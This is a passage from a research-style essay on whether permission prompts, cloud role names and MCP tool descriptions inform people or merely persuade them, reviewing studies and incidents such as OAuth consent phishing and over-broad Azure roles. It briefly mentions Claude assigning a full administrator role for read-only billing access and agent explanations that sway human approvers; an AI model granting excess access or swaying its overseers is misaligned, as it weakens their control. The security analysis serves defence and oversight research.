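If people refused far more often when the prompt included the command's effects, that would strongly support clearer labels. If they refused about one dangerous command in seven regardless of the prompt's wording, even with their own files at risk, better wording would do little, and protection would have to come from limits on access or an automatic reviewer.

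## Do explanations and app names inform people or only persuade them?

People can read a permission prompt carefully and still be misled. The app's developer usually writes both the app's name and the stated reason for requesting access, and a dishonest developer can write the same words as an honest one. If explanations raise approval whether or not they are true, advice on wording them better also helps dishonest developers.

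An explanation that informs people should help them tell justified requests from unjustified ones. A simple measure of this is

*discrimination = share of justified requests approved − share of unjustified requests approved*

Most experiments on phone permissions can't show whether explanations inform people or only persuade them, because they include only justified requests. Suppose that without explanations, people approve 80% of justified requests and 60% of unjustified ones. If explanations change these figures to 90% and 40%, the gap grows from 20 points to 50 and people are choosing better. If the figures become 90% and 70%, the gap stays the same and people have only become more willing to agree. Approval of justified requests rises by ten points in both cases, so a study must also include unjustified requests to tell them apart.

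### Early experiments with explanations

On iPhones, a developer can add a sentence to the permission prompt explaining why the app requests access. In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) showed screenshots of such prompts to smartphone users online. According to student slides about the study (Xu, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*), 568 participants approved 74% of requests with an explanation and 66% of those without.

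The researchers also invented an app called Party Planner and gave its request one of 14 explanations. Participants rated some explanations higher than others, but the choice of explanation made no significant difference to approval. The study had 772 participants, or about 55 for each explanation, and could have missed sizeable differences between groups that small. The result, which is usually cited as evidence that any reason works as well as a good one, is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

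Evidence from real phones seems to show a larger effect. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions over 30 days. Participants denied 7.1% of the requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of permission, the user's country and whether the user had expected the request. But the study was observational, and developers who explain their requests may also make better apps.

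The comparison also leaves out many refusals. Some apps show their explanation in a separate window with a "Not now" button, and a user who presses it may never reach Android's own prompt. Cao and colleagues found 540 refusals of this kind but did not add them to the denial rate, on the grounds that only 15% of apps were affected. Those are the very apps that gave explanations. If the 7.1% refers to the 1,804 explained requests that the researchers recorded, it represents about 128 refusals, and adding the other 540 gives

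*(128 + 540) ÷ (1,804 + 540) ≈ 28.5%*

which is nearly twice the rate for unexplained requests. The correction is rough, because one person may have dismissed the same message several times and some of the messages came from web pages. Still, the study doesn't establish that explanations halve refusals.

*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment with 473 people and mock-ups of 30 apps. Each participant tried four apps. Two asked for access as soon as they opened, and two asked when a feature needed it. One app in each pair explained its request in the form "This app requires access to your camera to...". The researchers worked out the purpose given in each explanation by examining the real app.

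Explanations multiplied the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by 2.73. For requests made when the app opened, this corresponds to a rise in the approval rate from 74% to about 89%. Asking at the moment the app needed access, rather than when it opened, multiplied the odds by 1.48. Participants who saw an explanation said they felt better informed and better understood why the app requested access.

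However, when the researchers asked what the explanation had said, only 49% of the answers were even partly correct, and 45% had nothing to do with it. The effect on approval was about the same among participants who had recalled at least one explanation, so the effect did not depend on people who had ignored the text. Also, 37% thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation. A dishonest developer would benefit from that mistake, because people would think the developer's claim came from Google or Apple.

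### Which words raise approval

In *The Power of Words*, the most detailed study of wording, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) first examined 720 explanatory sentences from popular Android apps. Of these, 58% named a specific feature, 12% gave only a vague purpose and 30% gave no purpose.

The researchers built 320 explanations from the phrases they found, combining four permissions (camera, location, microphone and storage), five ways of asking, a specific or vague purpose, positive or negative phrasing, and four options for an extra sentence, including none. Each of 960 participants saw four explanations, one for each permission. They chose "Allow" or "Deny" each time, then rated how informed, satisfied and in control they felt on seven-point scales.

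| Change in wording | Odds of approval multiplied by | Change in feeling informed | Change in feeling in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose ("to scan your documents") instead of "to work correctly" | 1.12 (not significant) | +0.16 | No significant change |
| Adding "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" | 1.43 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Adding "You can change permissions from device settings anytime" | 1.28 | No significant change | +0.13 |
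| Adding "For more information, see the privacy policy on our website" | 1.07 (not significant) | +0.11 | No significant change |
| "We would like" instead of "permission is needed" | 0.71 | No significant change | No significant change |

The promise about personal data had the largest effect on approval. Adding it to the study's plainest explanation would raise the estimated approval rate from about 64% to about 72%. The promise also made people feel more informed than stating a specific purpose did, although they could not check it. The apps were imaginary, so the promise was neither true nor false.

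A specific purpose, by contrast, made people feel better informed and slightly more satisfied with their decisions, but did not reliably make them more likely to agree. That is roughly what an explanation should do if it is meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

But people can feel informed without knowing more. The sentence about the privacy policy contained no facts about the app and no link, yet it raised the rating by 0.11, compared with 0.16 for an actual purpose. The researchers suggest people may have taken it as a sign of openness, or assumed they could have looked up the policy in real life. The study did not test what anyone had learned.

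The result for politeness is less certain. "We would like" lowered approval compared with the impersonal "permission is needed", and the researchers suspect that it made the permission sound optional. If so, a developer who wants approvals has a reason to hide that people can refuse. But politeness may have had little to do with the result, since "Please allow" had no significant effect and "We need", which isn't especially polite, lowered the odds of approval almost as much as "We would like" (odds ratio 0.80, also not significant).

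None of these effects is large. Together, the wording and the participants' privacy concerns and experiences explained only about 5% of the variation in decisions. But a developer with millions of users would gain many approvals from one extra sentence. In the sample of real apps, only 2% of sentences contained a reassurance about how the app would use the permission, so most developers had not tried it.

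Elbitar and colleagues recommend that developers make the promise if they will keep it, and want app stores to check that they do. They acknowledge that malicious developers could use the study's findings against users.

### A large experiment that found no effect

Berke and Johnson (2026), both at Google, got a different result in *Approximate vs Precise*. They asked 2,579 Android users in the United States to respond to location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, and randomly varied the reason shown. The table gives the share who refused.

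| Reason shown | Wallpaper | Local news | Ride-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Fuller reason, with no mention of advertising | 43.8% | 17.2% | 2.5% |
| "Your location is needed for app functionality" | 43.9% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| Similar to the fuller reason, but mentioning advertising | 42.1% | 15.6% | 2.3% |

No reason had a significant effect on whether people allowed access. For the wallpaper app, the fuller reason multiplied the odds of approval by 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.09, which rules out a multiplier close to the 2.73 found in the 2021 experiment. The results may differ because the 2021 mock-ups showed the reason in its own window, where it was harder to miss. In Berke and Johnson's study, only 32% of participants could pick from a list the last reason they had seen. Even among those who could, the reasons had no significant effect.

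The last row is the most relevant to whether explanations inform people. Many users would dislike advertising as a reason, so an explanation that informed them should have led more of them to refuse, but slightly fewer did. In this experiment, then, a developer would have gained nothing by hiding the advertising.

About 98% of participants allowed location access for ride-sharing, which needs it, compared with 57% for wallpaper, which doesn't. They seem to have judged each request by the type of app and paid little attention to the stated reason. In interviews with 19 American Android users, Bugiel and colleagues likewise found that the type of app, where people had heard of it and whether others trusted it shaped decisions before any prompt appeared. Trust in the developer was also among the three most common reasons Cao's participants gave for granting a permission.

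People often learn from an app's name what type of app it is and who made it, so a false name could do more harm than a false reason. None of these experiments tested false names, but attackers have used them.

### The false "Google Docs"

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an email, apparently from someone they knew, inviting them to open a shared document. The button led to Google's real sign-in pages, where an app called "Google Docs" requested access to their accounts. The app had no connection with Google, and its developer had entered that name when registering it.

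The consent screen listed two permissions, one to read, send, delete and manage the user's email and one to manage their contacts. Clicking "Allow" gave the attacker's app both. The app then sent the same invitation to the user's contacts, so the emails seemed to come from friends. The developer's address, an ordinary Gmail account, appeared only if the user clicked on the app's name.

Google said that it stopped the attack within about an hour and that the attack affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could be up to a million people. Google found that the attacker had used contact information but no other data.

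The permissions listed on the screen were accurate, and anyone who asked why a document editor needed to delete email had good reason to refuse. But the name made the request appear to come from the company that already stored the email, so the list seemed harmless. Google's figure is a share of all Gmail users rather than of those who reached the consent screen, so it doesn't show how persuasive the name was.

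### The Salesforce data-export tool

Companies use Salesforce, a cloud service, to store customer records. Its Data Loader program can import and export those records in bulk. In June 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign in which criminals phoned employees, pretended to be from IT support and persuaded them to connect a modified copy of Data Loader to their company's Salesforce account.

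The caller directed the employee to Salesforce's real page for connecting apps and asked them to enter a code. In some cases, the app appeared as "My Ticket Portal", which matched the story about IT support. Approving it let the attackers search and copy the company's records. Google reported that the attackers had deceived people and not exploited any flaw in Salesforce. Google later disclosed that one of its own Salesforce systems had been breached in June, exposing contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses.

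The name probably mattered less here than in 2017, because the caller had already given the employee a reason to approve the app and the name only had to fit that reason. An employee who saw "Data Loader" might have asked why a support ticket required a data-export tool, or might have accepted the caller's answer. In September 2025, Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting apps that an administrator had not installed, regardless of the app's name or how convincing the caller is.

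### When the explanation is true

Supporters of clearer labels can reply that these attacks are an argument for honest labels, not against labels in general. True explanations seem to help. Participants in the 2021 experiment said they understood requests better, and in the 2025 study, stating a specific purpose made people feel more informed without reliably raising approval. Without any explanation, people often guess wrong, as they did with Android's old permission lists.

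But users can't tell which explanations are true, and dishonest developers benefit from the trust that honest ones have earned. The better people are at reading explanations and acting on them, the more a dishonest developer gains from a convincing lie. MCP's developers had the same problem with annotations from untrusted servers.

False and misleading explanations are also common enough to matter. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that neither app platforms nor phone software prevents developers from breaking the rules on explanations, and cites research that found misleading, vague or incentivising language in iPhone requests to track users across apps. Apple reviews developers' explanations and rejects some that are not clear and specific, but a clear explanation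 can still be false, which is harder to check.

Research in other fields suggests that explanations can also make people less careful. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) describes studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice from an algorithm. It also describes a study in which people with more control over their personal data became overconfident and ended up worse off. The second finding resembles the effect of the sentence "You can change permissions from device settings anytime", which is true and raised approval, although other research suggests users rarely change their permissions later.

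The case for explanations is therefore strongest when someone other than the developer has written or checked them. Microsoft's consent screen already works partly this way, since the service that exposes a permission writes its description. The 2021 study also suggested marking explanations as the developer's own words, which would at least correct the belief that they come from the operating system.

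The same concern applies when an AI agent explains its own command. In the effect-binding tests, the trusted card did not protect simulated approvers who believed the agent until the agent's explanation was removed from the card.

### Separating truth from persuasion

An experiment that separated informing from persuading would need both justified and unjustified requests. For example, participants could try realistic versions of two photo-editing apps, one that would use their photos only for editing and another that would also send them to an advertising company. The researchers would use dummy photos to keep private ones from leaving anyone's phone, and would randomly assign each participant one app and one of these explanations.

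| Explanation | App that only edits | App that also sends photos away |
|---|---|---|
| None | No text | No text |
| Empty | "Needed for the app to work correctly" | The same sentence |
| Accurate | "Your photos stay on this phone" | "We send your photos to an advertising company" |
| Reassuring | "Your photos stay on this phone" | The same sentence, now false |

If accurate explanations inform people, they should widen the gap in approval between the two apps. If the empty sentence raises approval for both apps, merely giving a reason persuades people. If a false explanation raises approval of the second app, the increase would measure how much a deceiver gains.

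For the last row, half of the participants should also see a notice from the phone's operating system about where the app sends data. Without the notice, people who see two identical-looking apps have no basis for responding differently to the same sentence, so the experiment would only confirm that they can't detect the lie. Adding the notice would test whether people use independent evidence when it contradicts the developer.

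After each decision, participants should answer a factual question, such as who would receive the photos, and rate how informed they feel. If an explanation raises the ratings but not the number of correct answers, it only makes people feel more informed.

The study would need about 8,500 participants if each person made one decision. Each of the eight groups in the table would need roughly 1,060 people for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point change in the gap between the apps, a change about as large as the promise's effect on approval in *The Power of Words*. The total would double if each group had to be large enough both with and without the operating system's notice.

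## Do cloud role names match the access they grant?

Cloud providers name their own roles and have no obvious reason to deceive their customers. Their role names still matter to anyone who wants to limit a tool's access regardless of how the tool is labeled, because administrators often set that limit by picking a role from a list of names. Azure alone has more than 400 built-in roles. If a name suggests less access than the role grants, an administrator trying to follow the principle of least privilege will grant too much and believe the limit is in place. AI agents that assign roles can make the same kind of mistake, as Claude did when it chose a full administrator role for read-only billing access.

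### Managed Applications Reader

The invented "Reports Reader" role, with its modest name and single wildcard, has real counterparts. Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) examines the built-in Azure role "Managed Applications Reader". A managed application is software that a publisher installs in a customer's subscription and may continue to maintain. The role's description was "Lets you read resources in a managed app and request JIT access". JIT (just-in-time) access means extra permissions granted for a limited time. The role's list of actions had three entries.

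| Entry | What it allows | Does the description cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| `Microsoft.Solutions/jitRequests/*` | All actions on requests for just-in-time access | Yes |
| `Microsoft.Resources/deployments/*` | Creating and managing deployments, which set up resources | No |
| `*/read` | Reading the settings of every resource, of any type | Only for resources in a managed app |

Many of Azure's specialised roles include the deployments entry, but the `*/read` wildcard is more surprising. It matches 9,618 actions by Token Security's count. The "Workbook Reader" role lists three read actions, all for workbooks and their templates. Its name has the same form as that of the role with the wildcard, so an administrator would reasonably expect the two roles to be about equally narrow.

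As with "Reports Reader", the wildcard grants access to settings but not stored data. But it lets users see what the security team is logging, and Token Security found that it also exposes the source code and environment variables of some scripts and web applications, which are likely to contain passwords. Azure's separation of settings from data doesn't protect passwords that developers have left in those places.

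The description was less wrong than it looks, because the access a role grants also depends on the scope of its assignment. If an administrator assigns the role over only the group of resources that belongs to one managed application, `*/read` reaches only those resources and the description is nearly accurate. If the administrator assigns it over a whole subscription, expecting it to cover only the managed applications, it reaches everything in the subscription. The name seems to describe the scope that the role's designers had in mind, but the role can't limit an assignment to that scope.

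### Ten roles and one added sentence

Token Security found an unneeded `*/read` in ten specialised roles, including "Monitoring Reader", "Log Analytics Reader" and "Resource Policy Contributor". Some of their descriptions hint at this access. For example, the one for "Resource Policy Contributor" includes the right to "read resources/hierarchy". "App Compliance Automation Reader" grants only `*/read`, which is exactly the same access as the general "Reader" role. An administrator who wanted the narrower of the two and chose by name would pick "App Compliance Automation Reader".

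Microsoft rated the finding as low severity and changed the documentation rather than the permissions. The documentation for all ten roles now includes a note that their holders "can read control plane information for all Azure resources", which means settings and not stored data. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for General* has the same note for "Reader", a name that already suggests this access.

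Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* dates the new descriptions to January 2025. In May 2025, two months before Token Security published its article, Microsoft also renamed "Managed Applications Reader" as "Managed Application Publisher Operator". According to the new description, the role covers only resources in the managed application's own group, and only Azure's managed application service uses it, to give publishers access. The new label is better because it shows administrators that they aren't meant to assign the role.

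The renamed role still grants the same access. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Management and governance*, in the edition for Azure's Chinese service, lists the same three entries under the new name. It also covers three more of the ten roles, all of which still have `*/read`. The Chinese edition of Microsoft's change log runs to July 2026 and has no entry about narrowing any of the ten, though it groups many changes under "updated permissions for several roles".

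The added note appears on the documentation page but not in the description stored with each role, so a program or AI agent that retrieves the definition of "App Compliance Automation Reader" doesn't get the note. It gets a description that, in Microsoft's later wording, is of read-only access to a single compliance tool. The same definition includes the wildcard, but the reader has to know what it means.

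### A policy that grows

Some roles gain access after the customer has assigned them. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), administrators attach policies, which are lists of permissions, to a role. AWS writes and maintains many of these policies itself, including one named "ReadOnlyAccess" that covers nearly all its services. *AWS ReadOnlyAccess* (2021), from the security firm SpecterOps, shows what can go wrong, using an invented company based on several of the firm's real customers.

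The company gives all its developers ReadOnlyAccess. An engineer notices that this lets them see every user and access rule in the account, so the company adds a rule denying them access to the service that holds this information. In AWS, a denial overrides a permission, so the rule works. In February 2020, AWS adds a permission to ReadOnlyAccess that lets the developers search the records of a different service, AWS Config. Those records contain copies of the access rules, so the developers can read the rules again, although the company has changed nothing and accepted no update.

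The February 2020 change produced version 61 of the policy, and AWS had reached version 78 by August 2021, or about one new version a month. The policy described in AWS's *AmazonAppStreamReadOnlyAccess* covers a single service and had reached only version 5 by February 2026, eleven years after its creation. This is only one example, but AWS has many more reasons to change a policy that covers hundreds of services. AWS checks each request against the policy's current default version, so a change takes effect without any action by the customer.

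The access a policy grants can also grow without a new version if the policy contains wildcards, as Azure's Contributor role does. By version 78, ReadOnlyAccess included several wildcards, such as `ssm:Get*`.

The name "ReadOnlyAccess" was just as accurate after the 2020 change, because the new permission only allowed reading. An auditor who needs to see everything may want a policy that expands to cover new services. The company mistakenly treated the policy as a fixed list of permissions from which it could safely exclude some. A clearer description could state that the list will grow, but not which permissions AWS will add.

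### The power to grant oneself access

A role can also provide more access than its direct permissions suggest. Azure's Key Vault stores passwords, encryption keys and certificates. According to Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security*, the "Key Vault Contributor" role lets its holder manage vaults but "does not allow you to access secrets, keys, or certificates". The role's list of actions seems to confirm this, because the role has no permissions for stored data.

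A vault can control access to its contents through Azure's ordinary roles or through an access policy, which is the vault's own list of who may open what. If the vault uses an access policy, a Key Vault Contributor can add their own name to the list and read everything inside, because the role allows them to change the vault's settings and the policy is one of those settings. The role's description is therefore accurate for vaults that use Azure's roles but badly misleading for vaults that use access policies.

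The security company Datadog reported this to Microsoft on 25 October 2024. Datadog's *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024) records that Microsoft added a warning to its documentation six days later. On 11 November, Microsoft closed the case as "not a vulnerability", reasoning that Key Vault Contributors can manage access policies. Microsoft now recommends using ordinary roles for vaults, which allows only two roles, both meant for that purpose, to grant access.

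Administrators could easily have believed the old description. An older Microsoft training page, *Manage access to secrets, certificates, and keys*, recommended Key Vault Contributor for managing vaults. It contrasted this role with the general Contributor role, which it correctly said could grant access to the data, so a reader would have concluded that Key Vault Contributor could not.

### Agent identities and ordinary applications

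Microsoft's agent platform gives AI agents their own identities in Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. People who manage these identities can hold a role named "Agent ID Administrator". Microsoft's documentation limited the role to agents, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that in early 2026 people with the role could also take over applications unrelated to agents.

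An application in Entra signs in through an object called a service principal, which holds its permissions. Agent identities are a special kind of service principal. The role included permission to change the owners of agent identities, but Entra also let people with the role change the owners of other service principals. An owner can add a new credential and sign in as the application, with all its permissions. Silverfort, an identity security company, demonstrated this on an application with full administrative control of a test organisation.

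Silverfort suspects that Entra did not check carefully enough whether the object belonged to an agent. If so, the role's name, description and list of permissions correctly described what Microsoft intended, and the fault was in the code that enforced them, so nobody could have found it by reading the role more closely.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Few organisations were using the role at the time. However, about 99% of the customer environments that Silverfort examined had at least one application with high privileges, and slightly more than half already used agent identities. Entra's interface did not mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so administrators might have assigned it with less care.

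### Read permissions that return credentials

A "read-only" role can let someone do more than read if it shows them a password or key that grants further access. The name sounds safe because reading alone changes nothing.

To keep read-only roles in Azure from exposing credentials, Microsoft normally classes an operation that reveals a credential as an action instead of a read, so a wildcard such as `*/read` doesn't include it. Older Microsoft documentation described the wildcard as allowing users to read resources of all types "except secrets". The protection works only if every team at Microsoft follows this convention. Token Security looked for exceptions among the 9,618 operations classed as reads and found one that returned the shared key for a company's virtual private network, the encrypted link between its offices and the cloud. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and changed the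 operation to require a separate permission.

In September 2026, *Read-Only Is a Lie* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reported a more serious exception involving "Global Reader", an Entra role that companies give to auditors and junior security staff. Microsoft describes a Global Reader as someone who "can read everything that a Global Administrator can, but not update anything". The researchers, who work for the security company Cymulate, found that someone with this role could retrieve a live credential belonging to Connect Health, a program that monitors a company's sign-in servers.

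Anyone holding that credential could pose as the monitoring program and send data to Microsoft. Each retrieval also created a new credential and invalidated the old one, so an operation classed as a read cut off the real program and stopped part of the company's monitoring. However, the stolen credential gave no general access to the company's cloud, and the researchers' false sign-in events never appeared in its logs.

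Their tests also showed that a permission's name did not predict who could use it. An account with Azure's "Reader" role could not retrieve the credential, although the role's wildcard matches this operation, while an account with Entra's "Global Reader" role and no Azure role could. The service behind Connect Health ignored Azure roles and used its own list of approved Entra roles. In a second Microsoft service that worked similarly, even a custom role that listed the exact permission had no effect. A company that reviewed its Azure roles would have concluded that nobody had access to the Connect Health credential.

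Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and reported it resolved on 10 August 2026, while the fix was still rolling out. Kalendarov and colleagues advise companies to check for themselves that they have received the fix.

### Provider or customer

Under the shared responsibility model, cloud providers secure the service and customers decide who gets access. A misleading role involves both parties, because the customer relies on the provider's label when making the dangerous assignment. Token Security concludes that there is no easy answer to who is to blame.

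The answer depends partly on what a customer could have known.

| Role | Where a customer could have seen the extra access | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Applications Reader | In the role's list of actions | Changed the name and documentation but kept the access |
| AWS ReadOnlyAccess | In each new version of the policy | Added the access itself |
| Key Vault Contributor | In the list of actions, together with a setting on each vault | Added a warning to the documentation |
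| Agent ID Administrator | Not in the role's documentation | Removed the access |
| Global Reader | Not in the role's documentation | Removed the access |

Microsoft seems to treat a role's list of actions as binding and its name as a summary. It fixed the code when a role did something its definition did not allow, and improved the wording when the definition already allowed the access. This position is coherent because the list is public and exact, the customer chooses the scope, and anyone who finds a built-in role too broad can write a custom one. Removing a permission from an existing role might also break the work of customers who rely on it.

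SpecterOps likewise holds customers largely responsible. If a company starts with a broad policy and removes the permissions it doesn't want, it has to understand every permission in the policy and track every change. SpecterOps calls giving general staff ReadOnlyAccess lazy and recommends policies that list only the permissions people need.

The weakness of this position is that it leaves too much work to customers. Microsoft could correct ten roles once, but unless it does, every customer must discover separately that `*/read` in a role for compliance reports covers thousands of unrelated actions. Token Security objects that Microsoft left its customers exposed by changing only the documentation. This criticism is fair for any role that administrators assign by hand, but it is weaker for the renamed publisher role if only Azure's own service now assigns it.

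Custom roles remove unneeded wildcards and don't gain permissions when the provider edits a built-in role, but they wouldn't fully solve the problem even if every customer wrote them. A custom role that includes permission to change a vault's settings still lets its holder get into the contents of a vault that uses an access policy. And if a service enforces permissions wrongly, only the provider can fix it. Until it does, a narrow scope offers some protection by limiting what a role can reach, though Entra roles such as Global Reader apply to the whole organisation by design.

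### A read-only role that was too narrow

A role with an accurate name and narrow access can still lead people to hold too much access. *Maintain a read-only IAM role* (2026), an engineering record from the team behind the British government's website, GOV.UK, describes such a case.

Until May 2025, the team's engineers could choose among four AWS roles called ReadOnly, User, PowerUser and Admin. A survey found that most used PowerUser by default, which gave them more permissions than their work required. ReadOnly did not include Athena, an AWS service for searching stored data, so engineers had to switch roles whenever they needed it. Most stopped switching and stayed in PowerUser.

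The team replaced ReadOnly, User and PowerUser with a single role called Developer, which matched what engineers did each day. But Developer was now the least powerful role available, and it could change and delete the settings that keep applications running. Someone who only wanted to look around could take a public service offline by accident.

In June 2025, the team decided to bring ReadOnly back, mainly for engineers who are just looking, apprentices, and outsiders such as security testers. It also decided that the role should reveal no more than a person could learn by reading the source code. The new ReadOnly therefore can't read stored passwords or files in Amazon's storage service. This makes it stricter than AWS's own ReadOnlyAccess, which in 2021 could read some stored secrets.

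The Developer role solves the original problem because it is broad enough for everyday work, and the restored ReadOnly role now serves people with simpler needs. The record doesn't include the number of engineers who have since chosen the narrower role.

This case complicates the argument for strict limits. The people who avoided ReadOnly understood its name and what it allowed, but it interrupted their work. Some Cursor and Claude Code users switch off protections for the same reason. A limit protects a company only while people are willing to work within it, so whoever designs a role needs to understand the work people do in it as well as the permissions.

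### How administrators read role names

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of how administrators interpret role names. The findings about Azure, Entra and AWS come from companies that sell security products or services, which look for failures and publish the striking ones. Their technical claims are strong evidence about particular roles, since Microsoft confirmed the most serious flaws and its documentation shows the wildcards, but weak evidence about how often role names mislead people. Ten roles out of more than 400 is about 2.5%, but that counts only one kind of fault on one cloud platform, and some roles are used far more widely than others.

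It is also unclear how many customers have assigned the ten roles across a whole subscription, where the wildcard does the most harm. Microsoft could count these assignments, which would help show whether its "low severity" rating was reasonable.

Researchers could test how well role names convey access by showing working administrators a set of roles and asking which of a dozen operations each one permits. Some participants would see only the name, some would also see the description, and others would see the name, description and list of actions. Researchers would need to score underestimates and overestimates separately, because an administrator who underestimates a role's access will grant too much, while one who overestimates it may avoid a suitable role.

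The set should include Key Vault Contributor and state each vault's access method. If administrators who see the full list of actions still believe that the role can't open a vault with an access policy, publishing the list is not enough to inform them. Asking AI models the same questions would show whether an agent that assigns roles reads the permissions or relies on the name.

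## Do tool descriptions match what the tools do?

An administrator who doubts a cloud role's name can read the role's list of permissions. The only thing to check a tool description against is the tool's code, which MCP never sends to the client. The case for clearer labels therefore depends on whether tool descriptions are true, or at least whether someone can check them.

### Seven kinds of inconsistency

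The most thorough measurement comes from Shi and colleagues, who published their study of description–code inconsistency in June 2026. In their notation, the test given earlier for an inconsistent description is

`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

Φ (phi) is the tool's function and Ψ (psi) is its set of side effects. "Claim" marks what the description states or implies, and "act" what the code does. The sign ⊂ means "is contained in", and ⊈ "is not contained in".

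The researchers divide the faults into seven types, shown here with their file-search tool.

| Type | Formal relation | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | `Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act` | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | `Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim` | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | `Φ_claim` and `Φ_act` do not overlap | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
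| Vague function | No single `Φ_claim` | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | `Ψ_act` has a costly effect missing from `Ψ_claim` | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change | `Ψ_act` has a lasting change missing from `Ψ_claim` | "Search local files by name" | Opens the searched folder to every user of the machine |
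| Undeclared data leak | `Ψ_act` sends out sensitive data and `Ψ_claim` omits it | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the query to a remote server |

Some tools fit more than one row. If a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but actually searches local files and email, its description overclaims by including cloud files and also leaves out email. Shi and colleagues count each tool once, under its main type.

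### Asking the question both ways

Nobody could compare thousands of tools with their code by hand, so the researchers built a program called DCIChecker, which works as follows.

1. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts the description that a model would read.
2. It collects the function that runs when a model calls the tool, along with the project's own functions that this one calls, to a depth of three. It also lists sensitive operations, such as web requests and reads of stored passwords.
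3. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions to judge whether they are consistent. Separately, it gives the model the same material with instructions to look for inconsistencies.
4. If the two answers agree, including on the type of fault, the checker accepts them. If they differ, the model receives both explanations and makes a final decision, with instructions to disregard trivial differences.

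The checker asks both ways because language models tend to go along with the framing of a question. Two of the researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The framing had a large effect.

| Question put to the model | Flagged tools that were inconsistent | Inconsistent tools that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Is this consistent? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Is this inconsistent? | 78.8% | 100% |
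| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The first question alone missed more than half of the faulty descriptions, and the second raised many false alarms. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so many of the results depended on the final step.

However, the 97.5% overstates how well the checker would do in ordinary use. The checker had flagged half of the 400 tools, but it normally flags only about one in nine. Of the 200 it had passed, five were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% applies to all 15,123 tools it passed in the full study, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so it would have found roughly 83% of all the inconsistent tools. Because this estimate depends on only five misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

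The checker was also weak on vague descriptions. In a second test with artificial faults, it caught 26 of 40 vague descriptions, compared with at least 38 of 40 faults of every other type.

### How many descriptions are wrong

The full study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, all written in Python. No description was given for 2,170 of the tools, probably because MCP's Python software can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, so a developer who writes no comment publishes a tool without a description.

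The checker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description. Correcting for the checker's errors in the same way as above raises the 11.2% to about 13%.

About 35% of servers had at least one tool with an inconsistent description, but 183 servers (8.3%) accounted for 60.3% of the cases. If the developers of those 183 servers corrected their descriptions, the inconsistency rate among described tools would fall from 11.2% to 4.4%. In servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools shared the server's most common fault, which suggests that developers reuse habits and templates across tools.

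Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8%. The most common single type was the overclaimed function, at 35.4%. Many developers seem to describe what they meant the tool to do rather than what it does.

An overclaim often just wastes time, because the model picks a tool that can't do the job. It is more serious when the missing function is a safeguard. One tool's description says that the user must explicitly approve each cryptocurrency order before the tool places it on an exchange, but the code places the order without requesting approval. A model that relies on the description has a good reason to call the tool before the user has decided whether to place an order.

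Other tools would mislead a careful reader in different ways. One is described as converting a local PDF, but it uploads the file to an outside service. Another is described as only repeating a message, but it also adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. A third has a description about weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates, probably because of a copying mistake.

About 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with a description, had undeclared side effects. The 2.8% figure is a better guide than 11.2% to how often a description hides a change or a data transfer, although some undeclared and misclaimed functions are just as dangerous. Shi and colleagues did not try to determine which faults were deliberate.

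### What the documentation leaves out

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared the code of 10,240 servers with the documentation a person might read before installing them, such as README files. In about 13% of servers, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do.

This figure is close to the one from Shi and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Li and colleagues counted whole servers and ignored overclaims because they assumed a missing feature is not a security risk. The exchange tool with the missing approval step shows that it can be one. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method and ran it on their hand-labelled tools, it found 90 of the 197 inconsistent ones, while DCIChecker found 192.

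The earlier study also compared servers by popularity, using GitHub stars as a rough measure. The documentation fully matched the code for 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten stars, but for only 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. However, the worst mismatches, where the documentation covered less than 40% of the code's functions, fell from 3.5% in the least popular group to none among the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars. Popular projects may add features faster than anyone documents them, while their many users may notice the worst omissions. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a server's documentation is complete.

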